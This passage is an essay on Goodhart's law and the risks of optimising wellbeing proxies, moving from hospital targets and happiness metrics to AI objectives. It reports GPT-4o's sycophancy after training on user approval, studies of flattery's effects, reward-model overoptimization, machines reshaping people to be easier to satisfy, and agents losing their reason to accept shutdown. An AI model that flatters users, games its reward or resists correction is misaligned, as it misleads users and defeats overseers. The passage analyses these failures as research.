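Suppose instead that the minister's scores are perfectly accurate, except that a clerk makes a wild mistake in one score in a hundred. Each mistake adds a number so large, and so variable, that the programme with the biggest mistake always wins. A programme that wins by mistake has an expected value of 0, the average for all programmes. With 10 programmes, there is a 90% chance that the clerk made no mistake, and the expected value of the winner is about 1.4. With 100 programmes, that chance falls to 37% and the expected value to 0.9. With 1,000, at least one mistake is almost certain, and the expected value is close to 0.

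El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome of pursuing a proxy depends on how often the proxy has large errors. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pursuing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same pattern and adds a benign case, in which very large values of the true goal are more common than very large errors, so an extreme score probably indicates something extremely good.

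These categories matter in practice because errors are often related to value. Ambulance trusts that falsify their times may do so because their service is poor, so some of the worst trusts could report the best figures. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases like this, where value and error aren't independent.

Life satisfaction is scored from 0 to 10, so one person's answer can't be wrong by more than 10 points. The estimate of how many people a programme will help has no such limit. A minister who ranks programmes by total WELLBYs should therefore be most suspicious of those whose top ranking depends on an enormous estimate of how many people will benefit and for how long.

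### Goods that the measure leaves out

A measure may contain no errors at all and still omit something that matters, as the eye hospital's target omitted follow-up appointments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must end badly. They had AI systems in mind, but their model fits any agent told to increase an incomplete measure. It assumes that:

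- people care about several goods, and more of any of them is always better;
- limited resources force a choice, so that reducing one good always makes room for more of another;
- the agent's measure rises with some of the goods and ignores at least one;
- the agent pushes the measure as high as it can go.

Suppose a town cares equally about buses, clinics, parks and libraries. Raising a service to level *x* costs *x*² million pounds, and the budget is 100 million. The town starts with buses and clinics at 1 and parks and libraries at 7, for a total of 16. The council pays its manager a bonus that depends only on the levels of buses and clinics. As she moves money to them, she may pass a point where all four services are at 5 and the total is 20. But her bonus is largest when buses and clinics are both at about 7.1 and the town has no parks or libraries. The total is then about 14.1, lower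 than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's efforts settle at some final state, every good outside the measure ends at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem is that, for any level of overall value, however low, the agent will eventually bring overall value down to that level or below if an omitted good can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete measure as long as the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that no good can rise or fall forever without eventually reducing overall value.

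The theorem's assumptions are demanding. A town can't have fewer than no parks, so that loss has a limit, although the harm from a polluted river or a lost reputation for honesty may go much further. Goods also don't always compete. If better clinics leave people well enough to look after the parks, the manager may improve the parks without meaning to. And few human managers pursue a bonus as far as they could, because they get tired, feel shame or lose their jobs. The theorem therefore describes a danger that grows with the agent's power and single-mindedness, and explains why an incomplete target may seem to work well at first.

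A measure that includes the right end can also mislead if it gives even a little credit for a means to that end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple model, and Spencer's miser can illustrate it. Suppose he scores 100 points for each holiday, which is what he really wants, and then needs 50 months to save for another, so he averages 2 points a month. If he also scores 5 points for every month in which he has the full amount saved, he will score most by keeping the money and never taking a holiday, even though he values a holiday twenty times as much as a month of having the money.

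### The paradox of hedonism

A more accurate score would help the miser, but even a perfect measure of pleasure wouldn't help people who get less pleasure because they aim at it. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics*. A chess player, for example, will enjoy the game more if she tries to win than if she tries to enjoy herself.

Sidgwick replied that happiness can be the standard for judging actions without being the best motive for them. R. Eugene Bales gave this reply its modern form in a 1971 article, where he distinguished an account of what makes actions right from a procedure for deciding what to do. For example, the criterion of success for someone with insomnia is falling asleep, but trying hard to fall asleep keeps her awake, so reading a dull book is a better procedure.

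Railton developed the idea in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His "sophisticated" hedonist devotes himself to his friends and his work for their own sake, without calculating what he gets out of them. He remains a hedonist because he would change his way of life if he saw that another would make him happier.

Many people would leave a marriage that had made them miserable for years, and this doesn't show that they never loved their husbands or wives. Railton's hedonist may likewise still love a friend he would give up if the friendship stopped making him happy, despite the objection that this isn't true love. A more practical difficulty is that he has to notice when his life is going badly. He still needs some measure of his happiness, though he can use it once a year without spoiling his enjoyment of chess.

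The paradox of hedonism is less of a problem for a government. A minister doesn't need to be absorbed in chess for other people to enjoy it. She can fund chess clubs, let the players try to win, and ask them a year later how satisfied they are. But if she pays the clubs according to the answers, they have a reason to coach the players on what to say.

Separating the criterion from the procedure can also lead to secrecy. Sidgwick accepted that utilitarians might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. This is a serious drawback in a democracy, because citizens can't challenge a standard they don't know about.

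### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use several indicators. If the minister choosing among 100 programmes averages measures with independent errors, the expected value of her choice rises from 1.8 with one measure to 2.0 with two and 2.2 with four. But each measure costs money, and averaging doesn't help if all of them have the same flaw. Adding indicators doesn't prevent gaming either. Bevan and Hood cite a classic economic model in which neither a few good indicators nor many poor ones can remove the incentive to neglect whatever nobody measures. The star ratings had about 50 kinds of targets, yet a hospital with a scandalously poor clinical service could still earn the top rating.

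Another remedy is to accept any option that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the highest score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier proposals to limit how hard an agent pursues a flawed objective. Whether this helps depends on the errors in the scores. The table gives the expected value of the minister's choice from 100 programmes if she takes the one with the highest score, or if she picks at random from the top ten.

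| | Highest score | Random choice from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve errors | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Wild mistakes in one score in a hundred | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The threshold discards useful information when errors are small, but it protects her when some are very large, because one absurd score can't decide the result. To choose the better rule, she needs to know which kind of errors she faces, and that is hard to learn when large errors are rare.

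An ambulance service with an eight-minute target gains nothing by arriving in four minutes instead of seven, or by hurrying to a patient it can't reach in eight. Bevan and Hood mention strong allegations that some trusts reached 75% of calls in time by moving ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. If the government raises a target for anyone who exceeds it, managers learn to exceed it only slightly. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director would fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%.

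Audits can catch some gaming. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically checked the figures behind the star ratings, and suspected that ministers preferred not to know. They recommended independent checks, in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure and when. Organisations would learn the details afterwards. This uncertainty makes gaming harder, but it also means a hospital can't be sure in advance what it has to do.

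Frey and Stutzer propose an independent body to collect happiness data, modeled on an independent central bank. They also suggest separating the surveys from particular policies so that people have less reason to answer strategically. The drawback is that the government can then make less use of the answers when deciding on those policies.

Checking that the figures are honest is not enough, because every record in CAST could have been accurate and the drugs would still have killed people. Researchers had to count deaths to discover the harm, and about 37 more patients on the two drugs died during the trial than would have died at the placebo group's rate. But without a trial, doctors could have gone on prescribing the drugs to far more people because the drugs stopped patients' extra heartbeats.

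Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting people change the measure as they see its effects. In their model, this can make an incomplete measure useful even when the agent behaves as badly as the measure allows. The town council could stop its manager when all four services reach 5 and then base her bonus on parks and libraries as well. But councillors would have to notice that the parks were getting worse without any figures on parks, and then agree on how much a park is worth compared with a bus.

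## Wellbeing measures as objectives for AI agents

The designers of an AI agent have to give it an objective that a computer can use, either by writing it down or by having the agent learn it from examples. Anything they leave out may play no part in what the agent does. A town manager usually knows that nobody wants every park closed, even if her contract doesn't mention parks, but designers can't safely assume that an agent will take such unstated wishes into account.

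### Smiles as a sign of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) made an early proposal for machines that increase human happiness. He doubted that laws could keep very intelligent machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted the machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as a basic value, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

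Hibbard warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might raise it by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people's happiness scores are 8, 7 and 3, the average is 6, but it rises to 7.5 if the third person dies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, raised a different objection in a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would meet the machine's goal as well as happy people would, and that the machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace the people with mannequins. He later imagined a galaxy tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognition system more accurate than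 a human being, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered that examples of happy faces don't determine which other faces count as happy. Suppose a face has only three features, each present or absent, giving eight possible faces. A rule labels each of the eight as happy or unhappy, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the trainers label five faces, 2³ = 8 rules still fit every label, and they differ on the other three faces. For black-and-white images of 256×256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules.

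Learning systems don't choose at random among the rules that fit their training examples, and modern ones often sort new photographs much as people do. But Yudkowsky was concerned with cases unlike any of those examples. Hibbard could see at once that a molecular smiley face shouldn't count because he knew what he wanted the machine to do, and the photographs don't contain that information. Sidgwick's dilemma about health applies here too. Engineers can define a smile by the shape of a mouth without any view about value, but that definition includes worthless smiles, and to exclude them the engineers have to judge which smiles matter.

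Perfect recognition would not have solved the problem either, because a powerful machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard had revised his plan in 2004 so that people's agreement would continually correct the machine's idea of happiness. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the plan was flawed because a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would change them to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face objection, but considered it moot after this admission. The flaw he admitted is more serious, since it remains even if the machine never mistakes a picture for a person.

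### Approval as a reward

Companies that train chatbots have used a simpler signal, which is whether people say they are happy with a reply. The best-documented failure of this approach is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The company gives the model a prompt, rates the replies using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely.

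The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

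OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If people approve of flattery, they will reward it during training and approve of it again in the trial. The testers' vague unease was more useful because they were judging whether the model behaved well, not whether they enjoyed talking to it.

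In OpenAI's early assessment, the buttons were one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company published no figures separating their effects. It has since promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good, so it now relies more on people who judge the replies directly.

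### What flattery does to users

Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. In an example that The Decoder reports from the study, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

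Cheng's group then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group's average ratings were than the other group's, on a scale from 1 to 7.

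| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. The published version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

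The experiments recorded what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The researchers chose real conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to make amends. Calling the change harmful means judging that these people should have been more willing to do so. That judgement is easier to defend for the imagined disputes, where forum users had already voted against the person.

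Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering model, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering model felt better after their conversations, found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70.

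The flattered group didn't spend less time with other people, but they seem to have found that time less satisfying. The statistics suggest that this happened because the model made them feel almost as understood as their friends and family did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the model, but in the flattered group the gap was only 0.13 points.

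Flattery had no detectable effect on two other feared outcomes, people's intellectual humility and how understood they felt by other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a flattering model didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who used a neutral one. This seems to conflict with Cheng's results, but Ibrahim's neutral model took no side, whereas the non-flattering replies in Cheng's imagined disputes agreed with the forum that the user was wrong. Some of Cheng's effect may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

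Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of model without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

These results show that a company can raise users' approval and their mood after a conversation while making another part of their lives slightly worse. They don't show that flattery lowers wellbeing overall. A hedonist would have to weigh the better mood after each conversation against a loss of about a fifth of a point in social satisfaction, and the study gives no way to do this.

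### Measuring flourishing

Several groups have proposed replacing approval with *flourishing*, a word for a life that goes well in many respects. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, measure it in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They multiply each dimension by a weight, add up the results to get a total *F*, and define the return on flourishing as

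RoF = Δ*F* / *C*,

where Δ*F* is the change in the total and *C* is the cost.

They define flourishing as the extent to which all parts of a person's life, and her community and surroundings, are good. This definition is circular, but many of their indicators are not. For example, they suggest tracking divorce rates, and officials can count divorces without holding any view about marriage. But divorces may fall because couples are happier or because unhappy wives can't afford to leave, and only the first is an improvement. Ruan's group similarly warns that sickness absence or the use of support services may rise because conditions have worsened or because more people can get help.

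A weighted total also lets gains in one dimension hide losses in another. With equal weights, a chatbot that raises emotional wellbeing by 6 points and lowers relational wellbeing by 3 raises *F* by half a point. Ruan's group would reject the chatbot if relational wellbeing fell below an agreed threshold, or if any substantially affected group suffered an unacceptable loss. These safeguards prevent some bad results, but people have to set the thresholds and decide which losses are unacceptable.

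The ratio causes a separate problem if an agent simply maximises it. A project that adds 10 units of flourishing for £1,000 has twice the return of one that adds 1,000 units for £200,000, although the second does a hundred times as much good. The paper includes a formula that puts *F* into an AI system's objective and gives it more weight as AI becomes more capable. But according to the paper, nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and it isn't ready to serve as a reward function by itself.

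The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a model's answers rather than people's wellbeing. It covers seven dimensions, including relationships, character and faith, and combines the scores with a geometric mean so that a very low score counts heavily. A model that scores 80 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh has an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 59. Other language models grade the answers to open-ended questions. Hilliard's team tested 28 models and found them weakest on faith, character and meaning.

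A grader can apply such a rubric much faster than researchers can follow people for years, but it must judge whether advice to a grieving widow supports meaning or only mentions it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that a language model used as a judge becomes a "black-box moral arbiter" when principles such as honesty and helpfulness conflict, because nobody can see how it resolved the conflict.

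### Training against a judge

The risk grows when developers use a judge's scores to train another model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every reply would have cost too much, so they used a large model's ratings in place of human judgement and trained smaller judges to predict those ratings. They then picked replies that a smaller judge scored highly, or trained a model to produce them. The smaller judge's scores kept rising, but the large model's ratings typically rose at first and then fell.

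When they simply generated many replies and chose the one with the highest score, the large model's rating roughly followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the replies from the original model's, and α and β are positive numbers that depend on the judge. The rating is highest at *d* = α/2β. By *d* = α/β, all the improvement has gone, although the smaller judge still reports progress. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

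The researchers could see the decline because they had the large model's ratings for comparison. A company that trains a chatbot to promote flourishing has no such standard. If its judge overrates replies that mention community and purpose, training will produce more of them, and the judge's scores will rise. To find the mistake, the company needs evidence that it didn't use in training, such as a study that follows users for several months.

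### Letting people choose their own target

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also help people flourish. They call this *positive alignment*. They recognise that users may prefer flattery to truth, so they don't want to train models only on what users prefer. But they don't want a company to impose its idea of a good life, so they would let individuals and communities choose what a system should promote. A user could, for instance, authorise the system to hold her to her long-term goals.

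Letting users choose the target has the same attraction as desire theories that give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a woman asks her assistant in January not to let her give up on her novel, and in March asks it to agree that the novel isn't worth finishing. If the assistant always follows her latest request, it ends up telling her what she wants to hear. If it holds her to the January request, it may override a sensible change of mind. Someone or something still has to judge which request expresses the target she chose.

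One of their suggested measures avoids much of this. By this measure, an assistant succeeds if it helps someone finish a task while building the skills she needs to do it alone. A teacher could test this by setting pupils similar problems a month later without the assistant, and could mark their answers without a theory of flourishing. But the measure doesn't determine which skills are worth having, and someone who wants help with her tax return may not want to learn tax law.

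### Human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to avoid choosing people's goals for them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they propose that an agent should increase people's *power*, meaning their ability to achieve a wide variety of possible goals. In outline, the agent would:

1. consider many goals that a person might have, without guessing which ones she does have;
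2. estimate how likely she would be to achieve each one, allowing for her mistakes and for how other people usually behave;
3. combine these estimates over goals, people and time, with a preference for equality and against risk;
4. favour actions that increase the result, without always taking the one with the highest score.

This objective avoids the flaw Hibbard admitted. An agent can raise life satisfaction by teaching people to want less, but that doesn't increase what they could achieve if they wanted more. Flattery doesn't increase it either, unless the confidence it gives people makes them more effective.

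Defining power as being "able to achieve many possible goals" uses no evaluative word, but the measure still depends on what the designers count as a separate goal, just as Spencer needed a rule for counting an oyster's activities. If watching each of 200 television channels is a goal and visiting a friend is only one, a disabled man may gain more power from a television than from a wheelchair. The designers can correct this by grouping or weighting the goals, but they then have to judge which differences between goals matter.

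More power may also not always be better. A dying woman in severe pain may ask for sedation that will keep her unconscious until she dies. Sedation achieves her goal of escaping the pain but ends her ability to pursue any other. An agent that counted all her possible goals equally would keep her awake. It could reach the humane decision if it gave freedom from agony much more weight than the other goals, but that weight would come from a view about what is good for her.

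Heitzig and Potham suggest that gently increasing a suitable measure of power may be safer than maximising a measure of utility. They support this by working through simple model situations, so there is little evidence yet of how such an agent would behave among real people.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

Designers can build an agent to treat what they say as evidence of what they want, instead of giving it a fixed target. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a designer who writes a score for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. When the robot later encounters lava, it infers that the score is no evidence of whether lava is harmless or disastrous, because she would have written the same score either way.

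Suppose a robot gains 5 points by taking a shortcut across lava, and is equally likely to cross unharmed or to lose 100 points. The shortcut's expected value is 5 − 50 = −45, so the robot should go round. This method works if the robot recognises lava as something new. But the same caution would stop it from using a safe new bridge, and a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would be of little use.

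In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced in 2016, the person and the agent share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The agent learns about it from what she does. Such an agent might let her overrule it because asking her can raise the expected value. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 2. If it asks, and she allows the action only when it is worth 10, the expected value is half of 10, which is 5.

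If she gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, the expected value of asking falls to 5 − 8*p*, and acting without permission is better once *p* is above 0.375. The agent also has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain what she wants. This is acceptable if it has learned correctly, but Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the agent can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command when programmers make errors in the set of possible objectives.

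Until recently, assistance games were hard to use for anything complicated. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that could handle more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It learned what people were trying to build by watching them, and reduced the number of actions they needed. However, people may not notice anything wrong when an assistant flatters them, whereas they can easily see a misplaced wall in a game.

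In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argues that people are good at learning what others value if they are close to them for long enough, and that much more intelligent machines could do it too. He may be right, but an agent that learns from choices needs a way to tell when a choice is mistaken. Most people in Ibrahim's experiment chose the flattering model. An agent could conclude that flattery is good for them, or that they chose badly because flattery is pleasant. Their choices fit both conclusions, so the agent needs other evidence, or its designers' assumptions about wellbeing, to decide between the two.

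### Written principles

Developers can also describe good behaviour in words and train a model to apply the description. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own replies using a list of written principles. A model's judgements also replace many of the human ratings. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, in which it sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement.

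The constitution asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, and to avoid flattery. Claude can let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, but a lonely person who depends on Claude may benefit from other sources of support too. Anthropic uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense, rather than defining them as pleasure, health or anything else, and leaves their ultimate nature to philosophy.

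This avoids Moore's objection, since Anthropic doesn't claim that goodness is the same thing as some measurable property. A model that understands ordinary language can also draw on distinctions that nobody has put into a formula. It can recognise that a picture of a smile isn't a happy person, and that the novelist who wants to stop in March may be tired or have thought carefully about it.

But the constitution isn't an operational moral target, because nobody can tell how well a model follows it without judging what is good. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply to the novelist was kind or evasive. The constitution also has no units, so a health minister couldn't use it to compare hip replacements with cancer drugs. A company wrote it, and the model's users may disagree with the company about what a good life is. Laukkonen's group describes a version of the method that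 draws its principles from public deliberation. This gives more people a say, but they may still write principles that conflict.

Written principles don't remove the danger of training against a judge either. If a model grades replies by the constitution and scores warmth as care, training will make the replies warmer, and their scores for compliance will rise. Developers can ask people with different views to check a sample of the grades, and can compare models in studies like Ibrahim's. These studies remain an independent check only if developers don't train models to do well on the outcomes they measure.
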